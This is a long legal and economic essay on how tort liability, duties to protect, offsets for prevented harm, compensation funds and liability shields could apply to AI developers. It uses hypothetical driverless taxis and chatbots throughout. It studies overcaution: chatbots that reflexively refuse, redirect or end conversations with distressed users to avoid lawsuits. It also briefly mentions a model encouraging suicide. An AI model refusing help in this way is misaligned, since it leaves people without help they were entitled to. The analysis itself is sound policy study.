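There is little direct evidence on chatbots, but research on doctors offers a useful comparison. Defensive medicine is care that doctors provide or withhold mainly to avoid being sued. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert et al., 2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Usually this meant ordering extra tests or referring patients to other specialists, but 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up risky procedures or avoiding patients with complicated problems. A chatbot can act similarly by reflexively referring a user to a hotline, as a doctor might order an unnecessary test, or by ending the conversation, as a doctor might refuse to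 see a patient.

Surveys may exaggerate the problem, since doctors who dislike lawsuits have a reason to blame them. Studies of doctors' behavior find smaller effects. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) used records of elderly Americans treated for serious heart disease to compare states that had reduced doctors' liability with states that hadn't. Hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% where liability fell, with no substantial change in deaths or complications. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used a rule that active-duty soldiers can't sue over care in military hospitals, although their families can. It estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

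Liability does change what doctors do, but only moderately, and the extra care seems to be mostly wasted money. One reason to expect a different result for chatbots is that insurers often pay doctors for an extra test, so the defensive choice earns doctors money. A chatbot company earns nothing extra from a referral, but it loses little by refusing to help if the conversation wasn't earning much.

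More importantly, doctors can also be liable for doing too little. A doctor who misses a tumour or abandons a patient in the middle of treatment may have to pay for harm the disease caused, because the doctor had a duty to treat it. This limits how far doctors can protect themselves by withholding care. A chatbot company has no such settled duty, so defensive refusal could be a larger problem for chatbots than the 5% to 9% found in hospitals would suggest. The hospital studies also looked at people who received treatment, so they are a poor guide to what happens to people doctors turn away.

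### A duty to protect

Courts could give chatbot companies a duty like a doctor's. American law usually doesn't require people to rescue strangers, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did. The doctors had notified the campus police, who released Poddar, but nobody warned Tarasoff. The California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states now impose such a duty on therapists, 17 allow but don't require them to give warnings, and four have no rule.

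Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks a narrow version of this duty should apply to AI companies. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user in British Columbia whose conversations had worried its staff, but decided the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge in which nine people died, including the shooter. Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times in five weeks before the son's suicide and that the company never restricted it.

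A duty to protect makes the company liable for some harms it fails to prevent. The table shows how several rules apply to the example at the start of this section, ignoring subscription income.

| Rule | Company's result if the chatbot talks | Company's result if it refuses | Better choice for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for caused harm only | −$1 million | $0 | Refuse |
| Pay for caused harm and for harm it failed to prevent | −$1 million | −$5 million | Talk |
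| The same, but only if the company knew of the danger, and it stops monitoring | −$1 million | $0 | Refuse |
| Pay for caused harm and receive $1 million for each averted harm | $4 million | $0 | Talk |

The duty in the second row and the prevention credit in the fourth correct the choice between talking and refusing equally well, since both make talking worth $4 million more than refusing. But the company still loses $1 million under the duty. It would do better with no distressed users and could try to avoid them by banning teenagers or closing the product, whereas a prevention credit would give it a reason to keep distressed users.

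Lior recognises the problem in the third row. If companies have a duty to act only on dangers they know about, they have a reason not to look for them. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness now that the risks are so well known. That would probably stop a company from switching off a monitoring system it already had, but it is less clear that it would make the company build a better one.

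In practice, a *Tarasoff* duty is also much narrower than the second row. Therapists in California satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify the potential victim and the police. A chatbot company that could do the same might report people as automatically as it now gives out hotline numbers. Lior warns that this would produce many false alarms. Suppose one user in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitoring system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company reported them all, more than 99% of the reports would be mistaken. Human reviewers could remove many of these, but even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence.

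### What users would stop telling it

People also have to confide in a chatbot before it can help them or warn anybody. Miers and Yeh argue that many do so because no human is there to judge them and because companies have generally not contacted the police. Techdirt quotes someone who says ChatGPT saved their life because they could tell it they were suicidal without anyone raising an alarm.

Lior thinks the duty may be easier to justify for AI companies than for therapists, since companies have weaker obligations to keep users' secrets. That is true legally, but people's willingness to talk depends on what they expect to happen, so a user who learns that the chatbot may call the police has the same reason to keep quiet as a patient does.

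Some evidence suggests that this effect can be serious. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across American states as they adopted *Tarasoff* rules at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts or avoided treatment, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, which would be another form of defensive refusal. The study doesn't show which of these happened. It is also only one study, and states that adopted the rule may have differed in other ways that affected homicide. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a duty to prevent harm will work as intended.

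If a duty to report makes users less candid, how much that matters depends on what the chatbot would do without the duty. Suppose distressed users become so guarded that talking with them averts only two harms instead of five, and still causes one. Society then gains a net $1 million, compared with nothing if the chatbot refuses to talk and $4 million if it talks freely without the duty. The duty would therefore do the most good at companies that have withdrawn from these conversations, and could do damage at companies that handle them well.

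Lior suggests that users could name an emergency contact in advance, and OpenAI has proposed something similar called a trusted contact. People would probably be less guarded if they had chosen who would be alerted, and a worried relative is less frightening than a police officer. But some of the people at greatest risk have nobody to name, and for some teenagers the obvious contact is the parent they are hiding things from.

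## Counting prevented harm in a lawsuit

A duty to protect makes companies pay for some of the harm they fail to prevent. When someone a company has injured sues, courts could also give the company credit for harm it has prevented. American judges and juries can already consider benefits to strangers when they decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, whether it took reasonable care and whether its product was badly designed. But they don't count those benefits when they decide how much the developer owes.

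### Duty and reasonable care

Judges can end a negligence case early by ruling that the defendant owed the victim no duty, and they may do so because liability would harm the community too much. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks*, in which the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that employers owe no duty to the families of workers who catch COVID-19 on the job and bring it home. A no-duty ruling is a crude way to reward a useful activity, because it protects careless companies along with careful ones and leaves every victim without a claim.

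If the defendant had a duty, the court next decides whether they took reasonable care. Courts often use the Hand formula, named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is necessary if its burden is less than the expected harm it would prevent. That burden includes any new danger to other people. Porat's *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011) cites *Cooley v. Public Service Co.*, a 1940 New Hampshire case in which a sudden loud noise on the line gave a telephone subscriber a nervous shock. The court found no negligence, because protecting subscribers from such noises would have put bystanders at greater risk of electrocution.

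The AI driving service could use the same defence. Suppose it could prevent one of its two yearly injuries by keeping its cars off the road in heavy rain, but taxis would then carry those passengers and injure three bystanders. A court applying the Hand formula should find that the company acted reasonably by driving in the rain. Under strict liability, the company would pay $1 million for the injury even if it had acted reasonably, so it would stop driving in the rain unless those rides earned more than that.

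But a good overall record doesn't excuse a bad decision. If the company leaves out the $600,000 sensor that would prevent one $1 million injury, it is negligent even though its cars avert ten other injuries, because the cars would avert those ten with or without the sensor.

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's view that courts never ask whether a company should have released its product at all. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court said in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. If a court judged the release of an AI system this way, the developer could presumably point to the harm the system averts.

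### Defective designs

Where software counts as a product, victims can also argue that its design was defective. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. California's standard jury instruction requires the victim to show first that the design was a substantial factor in the injury, and the company then has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The jury considers how likely and serious the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

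If the safer design proposed by a plaintiff would avert less harm, that can count as a disadvantage of the design. For example, the AI cars' alarm, which warns pedestrians about other people's vehicles, might startle a cyclist, who falls off and sues, arguing that the alarm should have been quieter. If a quieter alarm would have warned fewer pedestrians, the jury can weigh their injuries against the cyclist's. The ten taxi injuries are irrelevant, because cars with quiet alarms would prevent them too. Since the company has the burden of proof, it may lose if nobody can say how many pedestrians the loud alarm saved.

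Some states also use a consumer-expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test gives little weight to the safety of anyone else. Ramakrishnan worries that product liability's focus on consumers distorts cases about bystanders, citing a suit against a fertiliser manufacturer after the Oklahoma City bombing. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit partly because the victims couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A court that overlooks harm to bystanders could also overlook the harm a product prevents to them.

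### Public benefits and the case for negligence

In *The Domain of Torts*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2017) argue that courts are more lenient towards activities that benefit the public. In one example, a bouncy house blows away from a child's birthday party and does $2,000 in damage to a neighbour's porch. This happens about once in 100 parties, so the expected harm is $20 per party, much less than the fun is worth. But they say a court would not make that comparison, because the fun is a private benefit. It would make the owner pay unless bouncy houses were a normal risk in the neighbourhood. However, if a briefcase falls from an overhead compartment and injures an airline passenger, a court has to weigh the injury against the cost of safer compartments, including cancelled flights, because air travel benefits everyone who flies.

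An AI driving service would probably get the more lenient treatment, but it would not get credit for all the injuries it averts. Airlines still have to take precautions that are worth their cost, and in the briefcase case the appeals court let the passenger's claim go to a jury. Parchomovsky and Stein also say that the law reduces damages when liability threatens a public benefit. Their examples include statutory caps on malpractice damages, which protect doctors regardless of how much harm each one averts.

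Ramakrishnan wants negligence to remain the main rule for frontier AI, largely because it lets courts consider benefits to others. General-purpose models have so many uses that their developers are unlikely to be paid for all the good the models do. Under a general rule of strict liability, if a model gave a student good programming lessons and the student used them to rob a crypto wallet, the developer would have to pay for the theft. The developer would also be liable if its model suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis and the patient died. Developers might respond by stopping their models from giving diagnoses, even if the diagnoses saved lives overall.

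Shavell and Weil would combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change what a developer lets its model do. In the example of the chatbot that averts five harms and causes one if it talks to distressed users, a strictly liable developer with a $2 million grant ends up with $1 million if the chatbot talks and $2 million if it refuses, so the developer still prefers refusal. Only a payment tied to the conversations themselves would change that, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a precise subsidy or that the subsidy would be easy to run. This argument is good against general grants but weaker against a credit for driverless taxis, which have one main use and cause injuries that are relatively easy to count.

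Negligence also subsidizes careful developers by the wrong amount, because what it saves them depends on the harm they cause, not the harm they avert. The AI driving service injures two people, so negligence saves it $2 million. If the safest cars anyone could reasonably build injured six people, it would save $6 million while doing less good. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even a perfectly applied Hand formula leads to too much risky activity, because third parties bear the risks that were too expensive to remove. That argument is convincing for activities that do little for outsiders, but the driving service averts far more harm than it causes, so its subsidy is too small.

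Ramakrishnan admits that negligence suits can also scare developers away from useful features, because trials are expensive and juries make mistakes, and suggests that judges dismiss more weak claims early. But when a model malfunctions egregiously, for example by encouraging a user's suicide, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer negligence without further evidence. A bigger worry is that the threat of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own products' dangers. A defence based on averted harm would give them a reason to study their products' benefits but not to look for the harm they cause.

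### How much the developer owes

A court that finds a developer liable normally awards damages for the victim's whole loss. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, allows a reduction for benefits only if the defendant's conduct helped the same plaintiff and the same interest that it harmed. A surgeon who operates without permission and causes pain can argue for lower damages because the operation spared the patient later pain. But if the operation enabled the patient to earn more, that doesn't reduce the damages for pain, because earning capacity is a different interest.

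Benefits to other people don't reduce the award. If an AI car swerves to save one pedestrian and hits another, and the company is liable, it owes the second pedestrian full damages.

Porat finds it inconsistent that courts consider the risks a defendant reduced when judging whether the defendant was careful, but ignore them when awarding damages. Porat proposed a solution in a 2007 article, *Offsetting Risks*, and restated it in 2011 with the example of a doctor choosing between two equally useful treatments. Treatment A has a 1% chance of causing 50,000 in harm to the patient's left arm, and Treatment B has a 1% chance of causing 40,000 in harm to the right arm. The doctor carelessly chooses A, and the left arm is harmed.

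Under current law the doctor owes 50,000, but Porat would reduce this to 10,000. If the doctor made the same mistake with 100 patients, on average one would suffer 50,000 in harm and another would avoid 40,000 in harm. The net harm would be 10,000, which is what the doctor would pay under Porat's rule.

The larger award can do damage only if courts or doctors make mistakes, because otherwise doctors could avoid it by choosing the right treatment. Suppose B costs 150 more than A but reduces expected harm by only 100 (from 500 to 400). A is then the right choice, but a doctor who fears that a court will get this wrong may choose B anyway. Doctors may also prefer treatments whose harms are hard to prove. Porat's example is an unnecessary caesarean, which can reduce a patient's chances of having another baby years later, when it is hard to blame the doctor's decision. Chatbot developers likewise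 have a reason to favor refusals, because the harm from refusing to help is hard to prove.

The same reasoning applies when one person is harmed and another is helped. A driver rushing a wounded passenger to hospital hits a pedestrian. If the extra speed increased the expected harm to pedestrians by 500 and reduced the expected harm to the passenger by 400, the driver was negligent, but on Porat's reasoning would owe only a fifth of the pedestrian's loss.

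This would give AI developers only limited help, because it covers only the risks that the careless choice itself reduced. Suppose the driving service can choose between two equally expensive versions of its software. One would injure five cyclists a year, and the other would injure four pedestrians. If the company carelessly picks the first, sparing the pedestrians would reduce the total it owes the cyclists from $5 million to $1 million. Preventing taxi accidents would not reduce the bill further, since either version would have prevented them. Leaving out the $600,000 sensor protects nobody, so the company would pay in full for the injury the sensor would have prevented.

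Porat expects resistance even in the doctor's case, because the patient with the injured arm would almost certainly have been fine under treatment B, and damages of 10,000 would fall far short of that patient's loss. One compromise is to reduce damages only when both risks fall on the same person. Patients might accept such a rule before treatment because it would give their doctors better incentives, whereas a pedestrian gains nothing from a driver's hurry. Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments*, replies that none of Porat's examples is a problem and that Porat has misunderstood negligence. Shmueli (2009), in *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law*, also criticises the proposal, mainly because it would be hard to apply.

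The compromise would exclude most of what AI developers do for strangers. But the pedestrians in the taxi example, like the patient, could benefit from the AI themselves. In the imagined city of a million people, each resident's yearly chance of being hit would fall from 10 in a million with taxis to 2 in a million with AI cars. Residents might well accept lower damages if the AI service would not open otherwise. They would have no reason to if it would open anyway, and those at greatest risk might object if most of the remaining danger fell on one group, such as children.

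### Who pays in the taxi example

A legislature could go further than Porat and count the driving service's whole record. It could subtract all the harm the company averted from the harm it caused and award damages only for the remainder, or it could hold the company liable only for harm beyond what human drivers would have caused on the same trips. Under either rule, the company would owe nothing for the two injuries it caused.

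The table compares each outcome with a city where the taxis keep running and nobody compensates their victims. The last two rows add a public fund.

| Rule | Developer | Two people the AI cars injure | Ten people spared | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages, if the service opened | −$1 million | $0 | $10 million | $0 |
| Damages reduced for net prevention | $1 million | −$2 million | $10 million | $0 |
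| Liability only above the human baseline | $1 million | −$2 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Either reduced rule, and a public fund compensates the victims | $1 million | $0 | $10 million | −$2 million |
| Full damages, and a public fund pays the developer for averted harm | $9 million | $0 | $10 million | −$10 million |

Every row adds up to $9 million, but in the first the service would not open, so nobody would gain anything.

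The two reduced rules give different results for a more dangerous service. Suppose the AI cars injured 12 people a year, two more than the taxis would have, but their alarms saved 3 people from other vehicles. The service would have averted 13 injuries, counting the 10 the taxis would have caused, so it would owe nothing under the net-prevention rule. Under the baseline rule it would owe $2 million for the two additional injuries, and its 12 victims would have to share that sum. The alarms would therefore save the company $2 million under the net-prevention rule and nothing under the baseline rule.

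Both rules are seriously flawed because they remove much of the incentive to take care. A service that injures two people a year could injure eight more before it owed anything, so liability would give it no reason to buy the sensor. The court can cancel the company's $2 million debt, but it can't make the victims pay the company for its $8 million of net prevention. If someone did pay it that money, each additional injury would again cost the company $1 million, and it would buy the sensor.

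Courts would also have trouble counting averted injuries, because they decide cases one at a time. In the software example, five injured cyclists might sue in five different courts. If each court subtracted all four averted injuries from the one injury in its case, the company would pay nothing instead of $1 million.

### Could a public fund compensate the victims?

The main objection to both reduced rules is that injured people would be paying for strangers' safety. Two pedestrians would lose $1 million each so that the service could afford to operate, and the ten people it spared would contribute nothing. Parchomovsky and Stein quote a New York court's answer to a similar complaint in *Losee v. Buchanan*, an 1873 case about an exploding steam boiler, that the victim receives "compensation for such damage by the general good, in which he shares". In the taxi example, each resident's share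 of the general good is a reduction in risk worth $8 a year, which does very little to compensate for a $1 million injury.

Under ordinary negligence, victims bear their own losses when the company that harmed them was careful. Rules that reduce liability for prevented harm would also excuse a careless company, as long as it averted enough harm elsewhere.

A public fund could compensate the two victims in full while the developer paid only the net amount, which here is nothing. This largely answers the fairness objection. The $2 million would cost a million taxpayers $2 each, which is much less than the protection is worth to them. But the fund doesn't restore the incentive to take care, because preventing an injury would save money for the taxpayers, not the developer.

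The fund could restore that incentive by paying for all the averted harm, as in the last row of the table, but that would cost taxpayers $10 million. It would be cheaper to pay the developer a fixed $2 million a year and have it compensate its own victims. Taxpayers would pay no more than if the fund compensated the victims directly, and the developer would still earn $1 million. But the developer would now save $1 million for each injury it prevented, so it would buy the sensor. The payment could not depend on how many people the cars injured, or the incentive would disappear again.

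Ramakrishnan considers a public fund tied to lawsuits and finds it needlessly roundabout, because there is little point in making victims win a tort case first if the government is going to pay. Victims could claim from the fund directly, as people injured by vaccines can under the American no-fault scheme, but then the developer's bill would depend on an official count of injuries rather than a trial.

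Ramakrishnan also sees no obvious reason to limit such a fund to people injured by AI. A pedestrian with a broken leg needs the money just as much if a taxi driver caused the injury. If the fund also covered those injuries and charged taxi operators for them, the AI service could pay its own victims without a subsidy.

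## Reducing liability for products that prevent harm

A legislature can reward prevention without spending money if it passes a liability shield, a law that protects developers from some or all lawsuits. The United States has used shields to keep vaccines, emergency drugs, anti-terrorism equipment and materials for medical implants on the market. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would give AI developers similar protection.

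### What a shield is worth

A liability shield saves a developer the damages it would otherwise have paid, so its value, like the savings from a negligence rule, depends on the harm a product causes, not the harm it averts. The table shows what a complete shield would be worth for five hypothetical products. We assume that developers would otherwise pay for all the harm their products cause, and that nobody pays them for the harm their products avert.

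| Product | Harm caused per year | Harm averted per year | Value of a shield | Value of a full prevention credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI driving service | $2 million | $10 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| The same service with the better sensor | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| A careless driving service | $8 million | $10 million | $8 million | $10 million |
| An alarm that warns pedestrians about other people's vehicles | $0 | $5 million | $0 | $5 million |
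| A voice-cloning tool that fraudsters use | $6 million | $0 | $6 million | $0 |

The shield would let the AI driving service open by turning the company's $1 million loss into a $1 million profit. But a careless rival would gain four times as much from it, and the alarm's maker would gain nothing. The driving company would also lose its reason to buy the $600,000 sensor.

Legislators can limit this problem by protecting only safe products. Suppose a driving service qualifies for protection if it injures no more than three people a year. A service that injures four owes $4 million, and would owe nothing if it prevented one of those injuries. It would therefore spend up to $4 million to prevent $1 million in harm, but nothing to reduce injuries from three to two. Conditions that require only paperwork are less useful. If the paperwork costs $500,000, the careless service will complete it to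 avoid $8 million in damages, while the alarm company won't.

### Four American shields

| Law | Who qualifies | Who pays victims | What victims can still sue over |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act (1986) | Companies that make vaccines the government recommends for children, and people who give them | A fund financed by a levy on each dose | Faulty manufacturing, inadequate warnings to doctors, and fraud, but only after claiming from the fund |
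| Biomaterials Access Assurance Act (1998) | Suppliers of raw materials and parts for implants | The implant's manufacturer | Materials that did not meet the buyer's specifications and, in limited cases, a supplier's negligence |
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Sellers of anti-terrorism technology that the Department of Homeland Security approves | The seller's insurance, up to a cap | Losses up to the cap, unless the seller also has a stronger form of approval that blocks most claims |
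| PREP Act (2005) | Anyone who makes, distributes or administers a product named in an emergency declaration | A fund financed by Congress | Death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct |

The vaccine law followed a wave of lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of its three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales, according to the Supreme Court's 2011 opinion in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*. Families who claim from the fund don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. For listed injuries that appear soon after vaccination, they don't have to prove that the vaccine caused them either. The law caps payments for pain and suffering at $250,000. A family that rejects the outcome can still sue, but *Bruesewitz* ended claims that a vaccine should have had a safer design.

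Through the levy, the people who benefit from vaccines compensate the people whom vaccines injure. At first it varied with the estimated risk, from 6 cents a dose for a vaccine against only diphtheria and tetanus to $4.56 for the vaccine that had caused most of the lawsuits. In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. Under either system, a manufacturer that made its own vaccine safer would still have paid the same levy.

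A levy also makes the liability shield worth less to the company. If the AI driving service paid a $2 million levy instead of $2 million in damages, it would still lose $1 million a year. The vaccine scheme helped manufacturers mainly because lawsuits could have cost them far more than the fund would pay for the same injuries.

The PREP Act (Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act) is harsher on victims. Its fund covers only serious injuries, pays nothing for pain and suffering, and requires people to claim within a year. By 2025 it had paid a few dozen of the roughly 14,000 claims over COVID-19 products. Many of the other claims were still undecided, had been filed too late or lacked medical evidence, so the small number of payments doesn't show how many people the products injured.

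Of the four laws, the SAFETY Act comes closest to rewarding averted harm. Officials evaluate each technology separately, such as a bomb detector or a stadium's security plan. They consider how well it works, how large the seller's liability to third parties could be, and, as a test of additionality, whether the seller would probably keep it off the market without protection. Courts have barely tested the Act's liability protection, which applies only to acts of terrorism. MGM Resorts invoked it after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, but settled with the victims before any court decided whether it applied.

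### Does protection from lawsuits lead to better products?

The best-known evidence on vaccines is Amy Finkelstein's *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004). It compared diseases affected by three government policies with unaffected diseases, and found that clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. One policy was the 1986 liability shield. The other two, a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B and a 1993 decision that Medicare would pay for flu vaccination, increased sales without changing liability, so the 2.5-fold figure doesn't measure the shield's effect alone. Finkelstein also found clear technological progress for only one of the diseases. For the rest, companies may mostly have been competing for one another's customers.

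Medical implants provide the strongest evidence that lawsuits can stop useful products. In Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo report that after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990, patients filed more than 600 lawsuits against its polymer supplier, DuPont. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant, and several other large suppliers also left the market. In a survey at the time, about 60% of polymer suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

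The shortage affected everything from sutures to heart valves. Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices, whose makers could still buy materials. They found that implant patenting fell 35% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other devices, which is the figure Gans cites. Applications to sell new implants also fell sharply. American law already gave suppliers a good deal of protection, but implants were such a small part of their business that leaving was easier than going to court. This is a good argument for the 1998 law, although the 35% measures the damage the lawsuits did, not how much of it the law repaired.

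When states limited doctors' liability, patenting of medical devices fell, most of all in the fields where patients are most likely to sue. Galasso and Luo explain that doctors who fear lawsuits want monitors and diagnostic equipment that help them avoid mistakes. Liability had given doctors a financial reason to avert harm with this equipment, and the new laws weakened that reason.

A third study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), looked at companies that were themselves sued. It followed 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020, 16 of which faced large groups of lawsuits totaling 215,483 individual cases. During the litigation, which typically lasted about seven years, these companies introduced about 40% fewer new products in the categories concerned. But their patenting didn't fall, they introduced other kinds of products at the usual rate, and the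 affected categories recovered soon after the litigation ended. Products that came out afterwards had fewer and less severe reported problems, and some of the missing products may have been ones that shouldn't have been sold.

The same research includes a test of a liability shield tied to safety. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices that pass the US Food and Drug Administration's strictest review should not face product liability suits under state law. Lawsuits over those devices declined, and companies avoided the slowdown in new products that usually comes with litigation. These results are encouraging for shields that depend on a demanding review, but they don't show whether the protected devices remained as safe as they would have been under the threat of lawsuits.

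Viscusi, an economist who reviewed the research in 2012, is more pessimistic about liability. He and Michael Moore found that American companies with higher liability costs spent more on research up to a point, but those with very high costs spent less. Viscusi concludes that courts are biased against new technology and that huge, unpredictable awards keep safer products off the market. Galasso and Luo cite the same work as evidence that liability usually encourages investment in safety. Both interpretations fit the finding, and the main difference is that Viscusi gives more weight to the companies with very high liability costs. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked limits on liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades, although states that adopted the limits may have differed in other ways.

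Most of these findings are compatible because the studies differ in whose liability changed and what those parties could do about it. DuPont couldn't make Vitek's implants safer, and it lost little by leaving the market. Vaccine makers faced possible damages far larger than their sales. In both cases, liability mostly reduced supply. Device makers, however, could redesign their own products, and they seem to have done so. Doctors could buy better equipment. The studies also measure different outcomes. A lawsuit can delay a product's launch without stopping the research behind it, so launches can fall while patents don't.

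Products can also become safer when their manufacturers aren't liable. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital revealed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. Courts cleared the scanners' manufacturers because the hospitals had set the machines up wrongly. Galasso and Luo found that patent applications for radiation safety still more than doubled relative to those for other scanner technology. Hospitals had learned of the danger and wanted safer machines, but pedestrians can't put the same pressure on a taxi company.

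AI developers fall into different groups. A company that gives away a model for others to build on is a bit like DuPont, because it earns little from any one use and has little control over it. The AI driving service is more like a device maker, which can improve its own product. A hospital that buys AI to catch its doctors' mistakes is like the doctors in the state study, so protecting hospitals from malpractice suits could reduce demand for such AI.

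### Protection in return for disclosure

The RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors their AI systems make when doctors, lawyers and other licensed professionals use them to serve clients. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it in June 2025. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would have to publish three things:

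- A description of the system's training data, test results, intended uses and risks.
- The instructions that shape its behaviour, including any hidden ones it receives before a user's question.
- Guidance for professionals on its known limitations and failures.

The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new problem, and would lose protection for any harm caused by a late update. Victims could still sue over recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

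Sen. Cynthia Lummis argues that her RISE Act would not grant blanket immunity and that professionals would still have to check what the AI tells them (Office of Sen. Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bill as offering developers limited liability in exchange for transparency, and predicts that public-interest groups will push for tighter terms.

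Leaving professionals liable preserves some incentive for safety, because a doctor who may have to pay for a wrong diagnosis has a reason to choose a more accurate system. But if a doctor reasonably relies on a wrong AI diagnosis, neither the doctor nor the developer pays, and the patient bears the loss. A developer that discloses a high error rate would also qualify for the liability protection as easily as one with a low error rate.

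The bill has not advanced so far. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025) still listed it in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, six months after it was supposed to take effect. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on 3 August, included only one enacted law in its selective list, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

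OpenAI backed a much broader liability shield in Illinois, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444). The bill would have protected developers of the largest models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion in property damage. It covered disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and those in which an AI system acts on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a summary of its test results. A qualifying developer would have lost protection only if it caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

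OpenAI said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities doesn't usually depend on whether the harm was intentional or reckless, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for very little.

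This kind of liability protection is worth most to the most dangerous companies. The company in the earlier example has $30 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing a $100 billion disaster. If it would otherwise be liable, protection saves it an expected $600 million. A more careful company with the same assets and a 0.1% risk would save only $30 million.

Supporters could reply that liability is a weak deterrent against disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway, and that a published safety plan might do more good. But a state can require safety plans without giving up liability, as Illinois more or less did. SB 3444 missed its deadline and went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The state instead enacted a law requiring annual outside audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported that law, the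 Daily Herald reports. Victims can't sue under it, but they keep their existing rights to sue for negligence or defective products, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027*.

### Protection in return for certification

The first version of SB 813, a California bill, would have let private organisations chosen by the state's attorney general certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone or damaged their property, the victim could have sued only over intentional misconduct. A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could update safety standards faster than a government agency.

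The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes how protecting certified products from liability could go wrong. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family would have no claim against either the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to investigate a certified product's dangers, so that nobody could show they caused harm on purpose, and certifiers might lower their standards to compete for business. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

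Consumer lawyers added that the shield was unnecessary because a developer could already tell a court that it had followed the certifiers' standards if they were good, and following bad standards shouldn't protect anyone. Business groups also opposed the bill, partly because they thought its terms were vague and gave industry too little say.

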